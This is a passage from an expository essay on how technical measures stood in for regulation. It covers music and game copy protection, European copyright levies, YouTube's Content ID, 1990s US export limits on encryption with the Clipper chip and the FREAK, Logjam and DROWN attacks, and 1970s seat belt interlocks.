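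Studios had warned that without the flag they might keep their best programmes off digital broadcast television. Congress never revived the requirement, and the networks continued to broadcast popular series and films in high definition. The harm that justified the rule did not occur, though unauthorised copying may still have caused losses.

### The end of locks on purchased music

The record industry's most ambitious plan was the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), which nearly 200 record, electronics and software companies joined from late 1998. They intended to put inaudible watermarks in recordings and build players that would check for them and refuse unauthorised copies. In September 2000 the group invited the public to try to remove its four proposed watermarks. Within weeks, a team led by Edward Felten of Princeton University reported that it had defeated all of them. Watermarks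 for AI output are also vulnerable to removal.

Felten's team planned to present its methods at a conference in April 2001, but withdrew the paper after the recording industry warned in a letter that the team could be liable under the DMCA. The team presented the work that August, after going to court. The DMCA had delayed publication of the weakness by a few months but did not fix it. By August, SDMI had suspended its search for a technology because its members could not agree on one.

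Individual shops then used their own locks. A song bought from Apple's iTunes store in 2003 would play on any iPod in the household but was harder to move between computers. From the start, the locks also covered only a small share of the music sold. Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, wrote in his open letter *Thoughts on Music* (2007) that online stores had sold fewer than 2 billion locked songs in 2006, while the record companies had sold over 20 billion songs on CDs without any lock. Anyone could copy a song from a CD to a file-sharing network, so the locks mainly inconvenienced people who had paid for downloads.

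In April 2007, EMI became the first of the four major record companies to drop digital rights management (DRM) from its whole catalogue. Barney Wragg, the executive responsible, told Zhang (2014, *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*) that DRM got in the way of how customers wanted to use their music and had never been able to stop flagrant piracy. He said other companies were so opposed that they stopped inviting him to industry meetings. The other three majors had followed EMI by April 2009, when Apple completed agreements to sell their music without DRM.

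### What locks did to sales

The companies dropped their locks at different times, so Zhang could compare them. She collected monthly American sales figures for 5,864 albums by 634 artists, all released before the change. She measured how much online sales of EMI albums rose after April 2007 compared with those of the other three companies, whose music mostly remained locked until 2009. This method, called difference-in-differences, controls for lasting differences between albums and for market-wide trends. Her preferred estimate is that removing the locks increased digital sales by 10 percent. Other versions of the calculation gave 8 to 13 percent.

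The gains were concentrated among less popular albums. Sales rose by 24 percent for albums that had sold fewer than 100,000 copies in their first three years, and by 30 percent for those that had sold fewer than 25,000. Zhang found no statistically significant change for albums that had sold more than a million, but her margin of error ranges from a loss of about 32 percent to a gain of about 23 percent, so she could not rule out that locks protected the biggest hits.

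Zhang thinks low-selling albums gained because people could share unfamiliar music with friends, who then bought more of it. She tested this on artists who had also recorded for other companies. When EMI removed copy protection from their EMI albums, sales of their less popular albums from the other companies rose too, although those were still protected. This is good evidence that listeners were discovering artists, since the convenience of unprotected files would not by itself have raised sales of protected albums.

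The 10 percent figure for the whole catalogue is less certain because the treated group contained only one company, EMI. EMI changed owners in 2007, and its unlocked iTunes songs initially had better sound quality. The other companies began selling some of their music unlocked on Amazon late that year, so not all the music in the comparison group was locked. If those sales had any effect, they probably made the benefit of removing locks look smaller than it was.

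The best measurement for games seems at first to contradict Zhang's. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games sold on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. All used Denuvo, which makes a game difficult to run without authorisation. Some were cracked within days, meaning that someone released a version with the protection defeated, while others stayed protected for months. According to heise online's *Games: Copy protection for games does not have to last long*, Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings explained the difference. He could therefore treat the date of the crack as close to random and compare games cracked early with games still protected at the same age.

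A crack in the first week reduced revenue by about 20 percent, and one after six weeks by about 5 percent, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. After twelve weeks the effect was close to zero because most games were earning very little by then. Volckmann had no sales records, so he estimated revenue from user reviews and player counts. Those measures could mislead if a crack changes how often paying customers play or write reviews, so the decline over time is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

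Both studies can be right because they measured different events. When EMI removed its locks, the product improved for paying customers. When someone cracks a game, pirates get a free version but paying customers still have the protected one, so they gain nothing that would offset the lost sales. The music locks also withheld less, because unlocked copies of almost every song were already available from CDs, whereas a newly released game might not exist in unlocked form anywhere. The albums Zhang studied were often years old, and many had more to gain from new listeners than from protection. A game earns much of its money in the weeks after release, when even a temporary lock can make impatient players pay.

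Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, especially as many players dislike it and it can cause technical problems. Some publishers remove it months after release, but publishers were still launching major PC games with it in 2026. His data end in 2022, so they do not show how long protection now lasts. If cracks arrived within days for most new games, the study's figures imply that Denuvo would save publishers very little.

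### The levies that locks were expected to replace

According to *Copyright levies* (Poort, 2013), Germany introduced the first levy on sound and video recording equipment in 1965. The German authors' society GEMA had earlier asked the courts to make equipment manufacturers find out who was buying their recorders. A levy makes such surveillance unnecessary. Manufacturers and importers pay a fee on each device or blank tape and usually pass it on in the price. Collecting societies distribute the money to authors, performers and producers. In return, people may make copies for private use.

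DRM threatened the reasoning behind levies, which was that nobody could control or charge for copying at home. Article 5(2)(b) of the 2001 directive allows a country to permit private copying only if copyright owners receive fair compensation that "takes account of the application or non-application of technological measures". If a lock prevents people from copying a film, its owner has no loss from private copying to be compensated for. In *The future of levies in a digital environment* (2003), Hugenholtz, Guibault and van Geffen read the clause as pointing to a gradual phasing-out of levies as DRM spread. Otherwise, consumers might pay a levy for copying a DVD that could not be copied, or pay once through the levy and again through the price of a download.

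Electronics companies had an interest in this outcome. BetaNews' *Will EU Consumers Choose DRM or Double-Taxation?* (2006) reports that Philips and Nokia were campaigning to scale back levies through an alliance that also included Apple, Sony and Dell. One of the trade associations behind the alliance promoted DRM as the alternative to an "archaic" system.

In 2011 the European Commission appointed António Vitorino, a former commissioner, to mediate between the two sides. His recommendations of January 2013 rejected the central prediction. *EU: Private Copying Recommendations fall in January* (Quintais, 2013) reports that he found none of the proposed alternatives justified phasing out equipment levies, which had raised more than €600 million in the EU in 2010. He did accept the argument about paying twice, and held that copies customers make within a licensed service, such as a music subscription,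 should not attract a levy because they cause no harm that needs further compensation. He expected revenue to fall as people moved from owning files to subscribing.

Later that year, in *VG Wort v. Kyocera*, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for governments to abolish compensation because copy protection was available. Poort and Quintais explain that, under the ruling, compensation is still due when a copyright owner could have used copy protection and chose not to. A government may only reduce the amount to encourage its use. Record companies had by then stopped copy-protecting the music they sold, so a large body of work could be legally copied and still qualified for compensation.

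Poort and Quintais disagree with the economic reasoning. A shop that sells an unlocked song can charge a little more because the buyer will want it on several devices, so the seller has already been paid for those copies. They regard selling without a lock as a business decision that deserves no more compensation than selling with one. This argument is convincing for copies of purchased music, but it does not apply to copies from pirate sites, because there was no sale whose price could cover them.

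The levies have outlasted the prediction by more than two decades. *The 60-Year Copyright Levies Saga* (2024), by DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association that wants levies replaced, lists 22 EU countries that charge them on devices. CISAC counts 31 European countries with a working payment system in 2026, up from 27 in 2017. According to CISAC, levies and similar payments raised €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024, most of it in Europe. After inflation, revenue is close to its level in 2007–2010. Countries kept revenue at that level partly by extending levies from tapes and blank discs to phones and computers. Rates vary widely, and DIGITALEUROPE puts the levy on a 128 GB phone at €3.25 in Spain and €15.50 in Portugal.

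The survival of levies does not show that private copying still causes much harm. DIGITALEUROPE cites a Finnish government survey that found private copying fell steeply between 2012 and 2023. Finland has replaced its device levy with payments from the state budget, so a country can end levies without relying on locks. CISAC's members receive levies and DIGITALEUROPE's members pay them, and neither organisation's account settles how large a payment would be fair.

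Locks on streamed files have recently begun to reduce the reach of levies. When a subscriber saves a song or film to play offline, the service encrypts the copy, keeps it inside the app and can delete it when the subscription ends. Dutch collecting societies wanted the levy on devices to reflect these copies, but the Court of Justice ruled against them on 16 April 2026. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Streaming Without Copying* explains that, in the court's main reasoning, the service is giving the public access to a work and the user is not making a private copy. Even if saving the file did count as copying, the user would not control the copy. The result for offline streaming is much the same as Vitorino recommended in 2013. The ruling leaves levies in place for copies that people control themselves, but it may cast doubt on levies for television set-top boxes, whose recordings are often encrypted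 and tied to a subscription.

### Content ID and the return of a legal duty

Video-sharing sites created a different problem because users uploaded copyrighted material, often without copy protection. Under the DMCA, a site is generally protected from damages if it promptly removes infringing material when the copyright owner complains and meets certain other conditions. It does not have to search for infringements. In 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for more than $1 billion, arguing that the site had lost this protection. YouTube introduced the system now called Content ID that year, and the two companies settled in 2014.

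Content ID compares new YouTube uploads with reference copies supplied by copyright owners. From each reference copy, the system calculates a fingerprint, a compact description of the sound and pictures that remains recognisable after small changes. When an upload matches a fingerprint, YouTube blocks the video, shows advertisements and gives the owner the revenue, or only reports how many people watch, depending on the owner's instructions. An uploader who objects can file a dispute, which goes first to the company that made the claim. If the disagreement continues, the claimant may have to file a formal legal complaint to keep the video down.

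According to YouTube's first copyright transparency report, Content ID generated about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021, more than 99 percent of all copyright claims on the site. In over 90 percent of cases, owners chose to leave the video up and take advertising revenue. For them the system is rather like a levy, except that it measures which works people use. It also settled far more disagreements than any court could have heard.

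Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 percent of the claims, but won about 60 percent of the disputes. As with the library patrons' few unblocking requests, the low rate does not show that the other claims were correct, because some uploaders may have feared a formal complaint. The 60 percent rate does not apply to the undisputed claims either, since uploaders presumably contested the ones they thought they could win. A fingerprint can establish that a video contains 20 seconds of a song, but not whether the clip is part of a review or a parody, which the law may permit.

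The evidence that Content ID held back legislation is weaker than the evidence for filters in *Ashcroft*, because no court or legislature named it as a reason to wait. Content ID did show European legislators that matching uploads on a large scale was possible. The Commission's 2016 proposal for a new copyright directive mentioned content recognition technologies. The final directive, adopted in 2019, left out those words but kept much of the proposed duty on platforms.

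Article 17 makes large video-sharing and similar sites directly responsible for copyrighted works that their users upload. A site without a licence avoids liability only if it made its best efforts to obtain one and to keep out works that owners had identified, and acted quickly on owners' complaints, including by trying to prevent the same work from reappearing. New, small companies have lighter duties. The directive also restores some of the flexibility that copy locks had removed. Users must be able to quote, criticise and parody, and a person, not only software, must review users' complaints.

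Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the central duties in Article 17 because they would force sites to filter speech before publication. In its judgment of April 2022, the Court agreed that large sites would in practice need automatic recognition tools, and noted that nobody at the hearing could name an alternative. It still upheld the article because of its protections for users. A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones would violate freedom of expression, and governments may not require sites to block material if the sites would have to independently assess whether it is unlawful.

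## Weakened and escrowed encryption in place of export bans

For most of the 1990s, an American company needed a government licence to export software with strong encryption, and it could rarely get one for general sale. It could export software with deliberately weak encryption with little trouble. The weakness was meant to let the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, keep reading them. Copy locks at least let sellers offer music and films they might otherwise have held back, but the only benefit of a weak key to the customer was that the product was legal to export. Weakened encryption has to be judged both by how long it preserved the agency's access and by how much it harmed the people who relied on it.

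### Key length

An ordinary encryption key is a string of bits (ones and zeros) that the sender and recipient share. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper's best attack is to try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days in January 1996, using one $83,000 graphics computer. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would take about 2,700 years, and every 64-bit key about 700,000 years.

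Two strangers who want to exchange encrypted messages on the internet must first agree on a key, often using a method called RSA. Anyone can encrypt with the recipient's public RSA key, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts. An attacker can work out the private key by factoring a large number in the public key, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to produce it. Mathematicians know shortcuts for factoring, so RSA keys must be much longer than ordinary keys to be as secure. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, treat a 64-bit ordinary key as roughly equal to a 650-bit RSA key, which makes a 512-bit RSA key weaker than both.

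### Licences for strong keys, exemptions for weak ones

US law classed encryption as a munition. An exporter needed State Department approval for a named product and customer, which could take weeks or months. Software companies often sold through resellers and didn't know who the final customer would be.

In 1992 the industry and the government agreed on an exemption for mass-market software. According to the National Research Council, the software had to use one of two approved methods with a 40-bit key, exchange keys with RSA of no more than 512 bits or a similarly weak method, and prevent users from changing either limit. The State Department then sent the company test data and a key. If the product encrypted the data correctly, control of its export passed automatically to the Commerce Department, which had much lighter rules. These conditions leave little doubt that the government waived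 the munitions licence because the keys were weak.

The National Research Council found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Diffie and Landau doubt that it pleased either side. A 40-bit key was too weak to protect a company's product plans, but even weak encryption could hamper the NSA if enough people used it. Interception equipment had only a fraction of a second to decide whether a message was worth recording, which was too little time to decrypt it first.

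No law limited the encryption Americans could use at home, and the government never seriously asked Congress for one. Diffie and Landau argue that export control had much the same effect as such a law. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and building a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive and showed foreign customers that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption everywhere. Diffie and Landau concede that companies would have paid for two versions if American customers had wanted security badly enough.

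### Export browsers and the export mode

Netscape, the leading browser company of the time, produced two versions of its browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Both had to work with the same websites, so Netscape's Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), the protocol for encrypting web connections, let the browser and the website agree on an encryption method. The browser sent a list of the methods it supported, and the website picked one. The list could include "export" methods, which gave a foreign browser and an American website a method they both supported.

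SSL's designers weakened each part of the encryption separately. In an export connection that used RSA, the website created a temporary 512-bit key and signed it with its normal, longer one. To encrypt the message itself, the second version of SSL could use a 128-bit key but send 88 of its bits unencrypted, leaving only 40 secret. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian describes this as sending all but five bytes of the key in the clear.

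Banks could get strong encryption more easily. The rules already exempted products of any strength if they were meant only for banking, because officials accepted that the world's financial system needed protection. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported in June that Netscape and Microsoft had won permission, after many months of negotiation, to supply their strongest encryption to overseas banks. Microsoft (1997) called its version Server Gated Cryptography. The export browser already contained 128-bit encryption but used it only when a website presented a special certificate, which Microsoft was licensed to issue to banks.

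The exception shows that officials cared about who held the readable messages as well as how long the keys were. Fielding (1997), a lawyer pressing for looser rules, reported the administration's reasoning. If police could not obtain the key to a 128-bit connection, they would have to ask the website's operator for the contents, which would not work if the operator was the suspect. Officials presumably expected a bank to cooperate.

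### A key with a part for the NSA

The exported version of Lotus Notes, an email and document system that many large organisations used, also had a 40-bit limit. In January 1996 its owner, IBM, announced a deal. Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been "desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution", according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). Customers had been saying Lotus could no longer call the product secure.

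Kaufman (1996), in *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, explains the scheme. The international edition chose a random 64-bit key for each message. It then encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key from the US government and attached the result. An ordinary eavesdropper could not read the attachment and faced all 2^64 possible keys. The NSA, which held the matching private key, could recover the 24 bits and had only the other 40 to guess:

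2^64 ÷ 2^24 = 2^40

The agency's task was therefore about 17 million times easier than anyone else's. On the student's 1996 computer, it would have taken at most 15 days instead of 700,000 years.

To stop users from deleting the attachment, the recipient's copy of Notes recalculated what it should contain and would not open the message if the attachment was missing or wrong. Kaufman acknowledged that someone who altered the software at both ends could still remove it.

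For foreign customers, the scheme was better than the 40-bit keys it replaced, because it kept out thieves and competitors and gave the NSA no more access than before. It also created a new risk, since anyone who stole the agency's private key would gain the same advantage over every exported copy. Lotus had published the arrangement, but some customers did not know about it. Treese (1997), in *The Swedes discover Lotus Notes has key escrow!*, passed on a Swedish newspaper's account of officials who found out only after thousands of people in government and industry were using Notes.

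### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with 56-bit keys. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps and persuaded AT&T to replace the encryption with Clipper, a new chip the NSA had designed in a hurry. In return, the government promised to buy many of the devices. AT&T recalled the original models.

Clipper's 80-bit keys were much stronger than anything else a company could freely export, but the chip required key escrow, meaning that someone other than the user kept a copy of a key. According to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), before each call the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit key for that call (encrypted with the chip's own permanent key), and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors or tampering.

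Police with a warrant would record the field along with the call. They would decrypt the field with a key common to all the chips, read the serial number and take it to two government agencies. Each agency held one of two shares of that chip's permanent key, and neither share was useful alone. The police would combine the shares to get the permanent key, then use it to decrypt the key for the call.

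Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wanted to know what stopped people from using the encryption without sending a genuine field. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had accepted the field, but it lacked the sender's permanent key and so could not test whether the field's contents were correct. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Blaze showed that a computer could try fields until the chip accepted one, after about 65,000 attempts on average. The caller then had Clipper's full protection, and the field contained nothing the police could use.

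The government replied that Clipper still served its purpose. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, argued that most Americans had "minimal privacy protection" on their telephones and that Clipper would improve it while preserving lawful wiretaps. The technology was voluntary, and no rival offered both. The argument about privacy was fair, since Blaze's method exposed nobody's calls. The argument about wiretaps was less convincing, because if Clipper had become the standard, someone with an altered device could have called any ordinary Clipper user without the police being able to listen in.

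Clipper never came near that level of coverage. Buyers had to trust a secret NSA cipher and an unproven system for guarding the keys. They also had to pay for a chip when software was starting to do the same job, and the AT&T device cost more than $1,000. Criminals had little reason to choose encryption that the government had announced it could read. AT&T was the only company that made a complete product with the system, so Clipper failed for lack of demand before bypassing it could become a practical problem.

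The government tried escrow again under the name "key recovery". In December 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration (1996) offered to let companies export 56-bit products if they committed to developing products with recoverable keys. Diffie and Landau note that the offer was meant to last two years but ended sooner. In September 1998 the government let companies export 56-bit products without that commitment.

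### Why the controls ended

Faster computers made the 40-bit limit hard to defend. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message in eight days on about 120 workstations, and he pointed out that many people had access to that much computing power. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine built for the purpose. Faster computers explain why short keys stopped protecting people, but they gave the NSA no less reason to keep 128-bit keys out of foreign hands.

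American companies said foreign rivals were filling the gap. By March 1996, one survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. The National Research Council thought both sides had overstated their case. Plenty of foreign encryption was available, but very few foreign companies built it into the office software most people bought.

Online shops needed encryption that customers would trust. Netscape told Congress in 1996 that Omaha Steaks, a mail-order butcher, refused to sell over the web to anyone without a 128-bit connection. Programmers were also publishing encryption software free on the internet, so there was no manufacturer the government could require to apply for a licence. MIT Press had printed the code of one such program, Pretty Good Privacy, as a book in scannable type, and the government did not challenge it.

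Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued in court that the First Amendment protected his right to publish encryption code online. He won before a trial judge and again on appeal in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the export rules changed first and the rehearing never took place.

The order of events suggests that Congress did most to force the decision. In 1999 a bill to free encryption exports passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. As it headed for a vote, Vice President Al Gore announced on 16 September that the government would make similar changes. Under the new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries the government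 linked to terrorism. The rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Diffie and Landau point out that by acting first, the administration kept more control of the regulations than a statute would have left it. They were long-standing critics of the controls, but the sequence of dates supports their account.

By then the controls had given the NSA several more years. Even Kaufman, whose company opposed them, wrote in 1996 that they had succeeded by one important measure, because most of the world's communications were still unencrypted. It is uncertain how much the controls contributed to this. The National Research Council observed that few Americans used encryption either, although they were free to, and that many people did not think about security. The controls did not stop major foreign powers from building their own systems.

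### The code that stayed behind

InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser* reports that Netscape offered its 128-bit browser worldwide, in 23 languages, after the new rules came out. Nobody needed the export mode for legal reasons any more, but older software still used it, and website operators had long followed advice to support every method for compatibility. The designers of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the successor to SSL, had included export methods in its first version in 1999. Fifteen years later, researchers found three ways to exploit the remaining support for these methods.

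The first was FREAK, which researchers announced on 3 March 2015. It requires an attacker who can intercept and change traffic between a browser and a website, such as the operator of a wireless network. Adrian's diagrams show the steps:

1. The browser asks for normal RSA encryption. This first message is not yet encrypted, so the attacker can change the request to export RSA.
2. The website sends back a temporary 512-bit key with its genuine signature. The attacker edits the reply so that it appears to agree to normal RSA.
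3. The browser should reject a short key that it did not ask for. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted it.
4. The attacker factors the 512-bit key, recovers the secret that the browser sent and forges the final messages that are supposed to reveal tampering.

Edward Felten reports in Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* that factoring one export key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. That is too slow to intercept a single website visit, but Edge (2015) explains in *The FREAK crypto downgrade attack* that a widely used web server program created one export key when it started and reused it until someone restarted it. An attacker who had broken that key could read or alter later connections as they happened.

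Logjam followed in May 2015. It worked in much the same way against Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key, in which both sides do calculations with a large prime number. The export version used a 512-bit prime. This time the fault was in the protocol rather than in particular browsers, because a browser could not distinguish an export exchange from a normal one. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the paper that introduced the attack, reports that after a week of preparation for one prime, the researchers needed about a minute to break each connection that used it. About 82 percent of vulnerable servers used that prime.

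DROWN, announced in March 2016, could decrypt modern, well-encrypted connections without weakening them first. The attacker recorded the connections, then sent altered pieces of them to any server that used the same RSA key and still accepted SSL version 2, which was obsolete by 1996. That server replied using 40-bit export encryption, and each time the attacker broke it, they learned a little about the original secret. About 40,000 queries and $440 of computing were enough to decrypt one out of 900 recorded connections, and a bug in many servers made a much faster version of the attack possible.

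Researchers scanned the internet to measure how many servers were vulnerable when each attack became public. The FREAK figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), the Logjam figures from Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), and the DROWN figures from Adrian.

| Attack | Top million web domains | Servers with certificates that browsers trust | All servers with encrypted web pages |
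|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
| Logjam | 8.4% | 3.4% | not given |
| DROWN | 25% | 22% | 33% |

The rows and columns count different things. For FREAK and Logjam, a server counted if it accepted the relevant export method. FREAK also required a browser with the bug, so a smaller share of connections was at risk. FREAK's rate was much higher among trusted servers than among popular domains, probably because a few companies that deliver pages for many websites ran huge numbers of servers. For DROWN, only about 17 percent of web servers accepted the old version of SSL themselves. The other vulnerable servers shared a key with one that did, sometimes an organisation's forgotten mail server.

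Cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) listed the NSA, the White House and the FBI's tip page among the sites exposed to FREAK. Most operators acted quickly once they knew. The share of trusted servers accepting export RSA fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent in a week, and to 1.8 percent a year later. DROWN was harder to fix because operators had to find every old machine that used the same key. Almost four weeks after DROWN was announced, 28 percent of web servers were still vulnerable.

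There is no good evidence that criminals used any of the three attacks. Adrian told Threatpost (2016) that probably nobody had, except perhaps governments in the case of FREAK. The recorded harm is therefore a large, needless risk and the work of removing it. Programmers who wrote the bugs and operators who left old methods switched on share the blame, but without the export rules there would have been no weak methods to leave on. Attackers could still exploit an unused export mode against people with modern software, whereas a disconnected seat belt interlock did no harm to the driver after Congress ended that requirement. The government had repealed the export rules without making anyone responsible for removing the code.

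### The dispute over access since 2015

Governments no longer ask for short keys. Many messaging services now use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient have the keys, so a company that receives a warrant cannot hand over readable messages. Police and ministers argue that this puts evidence of terrorism and child abuse beyond the reach of any court. They want companies to keep a means of access to messages, for use only with legal authority.

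The history of export encryption, which cryptographers usually cite against escrow, is only partly relevant. Adrian himself distinguishes weakened encryption from a back door. A 40-bit key is weak against everyone, whereas an escrowed key is weak only against whoever holds the copy. FREAK, Logjam and DROWN are good evidence that extra modes make a protocol fragile and outlast their purpose, but not that a government would lose an escrowed key. A more direct warning that lawful access can give intruders something to steal came in November 2024, when US agencies said that hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders.

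Britain has taken the dispute furthest. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to backups protected by its strongest encryption, an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection. Apple stopped offering the feature to British customers that February, leaving them less protected from hackers as well as the police. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October newspapers were reporting a second order, limited to British users, and the dispute was still unresolved at the start of 2026. Limiting access by country brings back a problem from the 1990s. Adrian argues that software cannot reliably assign encryption by nationality, because internet traffic crosses borders, and a British user's backup may also contain messages from people elsewhere.

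The European Union has debated a method that does not require access to encryption keys. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to look for child abuse material, even in encrypted conversations. A service could comply by checking pictures on the sender's phone before encrypting them. Supporters say this protects children without weakening the encryption. Opponents reply that a message the phone has already inspected is no longer private, and that a government could later extend the search to other material. False alarms are also a problem, as with web filters, because almost all the messages scanned would be innocent.

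The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their version of the proposed law. Their version would still make permanent companies' temporary right to scan voluntarily, which was due to expire in April 2026. Parliament and the governments continued negotiating into 2026.

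## Seat belt interlocks, automatic belts and air bags

A seat belt works only if someone fastens it, unlike weakened encryption, which affected people whether or not they knew about it. By 1970 federal standards had put belts in new American cars, but few people wore them. *Safety Sells*, a history of air bag regulation (Albaum, 2005), reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) observed more than 4,000 drivers of 1968–1971 cars and found that 16 percent wore lap belts in large metropolitan areas and 9 percent in small cities. Albaum had been an executive at an insurance company that supported air bag requirements, and he says he is not neutral. He drew on White House memos, sworn testimony and interviews with people on several sides of the dispute.

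One remedy was to require people by law to wear seat belts. The Australian state of Victoria passed the first such law in December 1970. Belt use in its metropolitan areas reached 75 percent, and over the first nine months 24 percent fewer car occupants died there than in the same period a year earlier. In the United States, belt laws were up to the states. At least twelve state legislatures considered one in 1972, but none passed it. Advertising was not an effective substitute. Researchers showed belt messages in prime time to half of 13,000 subscribers on a cable network, and belt use did not differ significantly between the two halves.

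The alternative was protection that did not depend on occupants buckling up. An air bag inflates in a crash, and an automatic belt moves into place when the occupant shuts the door. NHTSA called these devices passive restraints and planned to require them from August 1973.

### The bargain behind the interlock

On 27 April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company met President Richard Nixon and complained about the cost of safety rules, especially those on air bags. Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon told him to have Transportation Secretary John Volpe stop the air bag regulations. Volpe objected, and his department then negotiated with the manufacturers. A rule published that October delayed the automatic restraint requirement until August 1975 and let carmakers fit an ignition interlock in the meantime.

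NHTSA had no research to cite on whether interlocks worked, because none existed. Its administrator, Douglas Toms, later described the interlock as a way to grant the delay in the automatic restraint rule while doing something that seemed likely to raise belt use. Ford had promoted the idea, but Albaum found no direct evidence that the White House suggested it. He thinks it most likely emerged from the negotiations as a way to delay the rule.

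Albaum's account ties the interlock to the delay more closely than the Transportation Research Board's does. In the Board's account, the interlock filled a gap that already existed. If Albaum is right, the interlock displaced a legal rule, although that rule itself required a device. Some carmakers hoped the displacement would be permanent. Volpe reported in a memo that Ford and Chrysler expected to prove that belts with interlocks prevented as many deaths as automatic restraints, after which the air bag requirement "would fully disappear".

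### Beating the buzzer and the interlock

Most new cars already had the buzzer and warning light introduced in 1972, which came on for at least a minute if the driver put the car in gear while anyone in the front outer seats was unbelted. The sensor detected only whether the belt was buckled or pulled out. According to the Transportation Research Board, drivers most often silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled and tucking it behind the seat, or by tying a knot in it so that it could not retract.

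The interlock defeated both tricks by checking the order of events. The occupant had to sit down before using the belt, so the engine would not start if the belt was already buckled behind the driver's back. A warning also sounded if someone unfastened a belt during the trip. However, the interlock also accepted an unbuckled belt if it was pulled out more than four inches. Many owners disabled the device altogether, often with a mechanic's help.

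### Why rental cars misled

The Transportation Research Board could find only one study that NHTSA had funded before the agency required interlocks. In it, Cohen and Brown compared belt use in rental cars with different equipment. Drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars with no device, 51 percent with one type of reminder, 49 percent with another, and 56 percent with both a reminder and an interlock. The difference between the reminder-only cars and the interlock cars was not statistically significant.

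People's own cars gave a different result. IIHS observed 5,600 cars of the 1972 model year, about half of them with the buzzer, and found 18 percent of drivers belted in cars with it and 16 percent in cars without it. The safety researcher Leon Robertson later counted belts at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas:

| Car | Lap and shoulder belts | Lap belt only | Any belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, no reminder | not given | not given | 23% |
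| 1972, buzzer | not given | not given | 25% |
| 1973, buzzer | 7% | 21% | 28% |
| 1974, interlock | 48% | 11% | 59% |

People who rent a car for a few days have little reason to tamper with it, so the rental study missed the buzzer's main weakness, which was that owners could easily silence it for good. In the study, the buzzer appeared capable of doubling belt use, but in private cars it added about two percentage points. The interlock appeared hardly better than the buzzer, but on the street it at first produced about twice as much belt use. The study did contain a warning, since a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

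Robertson's count took place while the interlock cars were fairly new. The 19-city study likewise found an early jump in belt use, to about 67 percent, before owners disconnected the device. In March 1974, NHTSA estimated belt use in interlock cars at about 60 percent and expected it to fall as owners learned to defeat the system.

The early gain in belt use extended beyond careful drivers who seldom crash. University of Michigan researchers examined cars that had been in crashes serious enough to need towing and found that people in the 1974 cars were ten times as likely to be wearing both lap and shoulder belts as people in the 1973 cars. The multiple is so large partly because hardly anyone had worn both before.

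In the Phoenix airport study, the eight-second chime that followed the interlock had no such early success. Devices tend to look more effective in rental cars than they are, so the chime's failure there is strong evidence against it. The most effective system in the study added the interlock's requirement that the driver sit down before buckling, and a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up.

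### Congress bans the requirement

By 19 October 1973, about two months after the interlock requirement took effect, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about it, over 98 percent of them hostile. Newspapers reported on stranded motorists. Before production began, General Motors and Chrysler had warned the agency that the interlock might be unreliable and asked it to drop the device. On 12 August 1974, after a debate about breakdowns and personal liberty, the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to forbid the requirement. The Senate backed a similar measure by 64 to 21 a month later.

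The resulting law, signed in late October, stopped NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for the eight-second limit. Carmakers could still install stronger devices, but for years they were wary of annoying customers.

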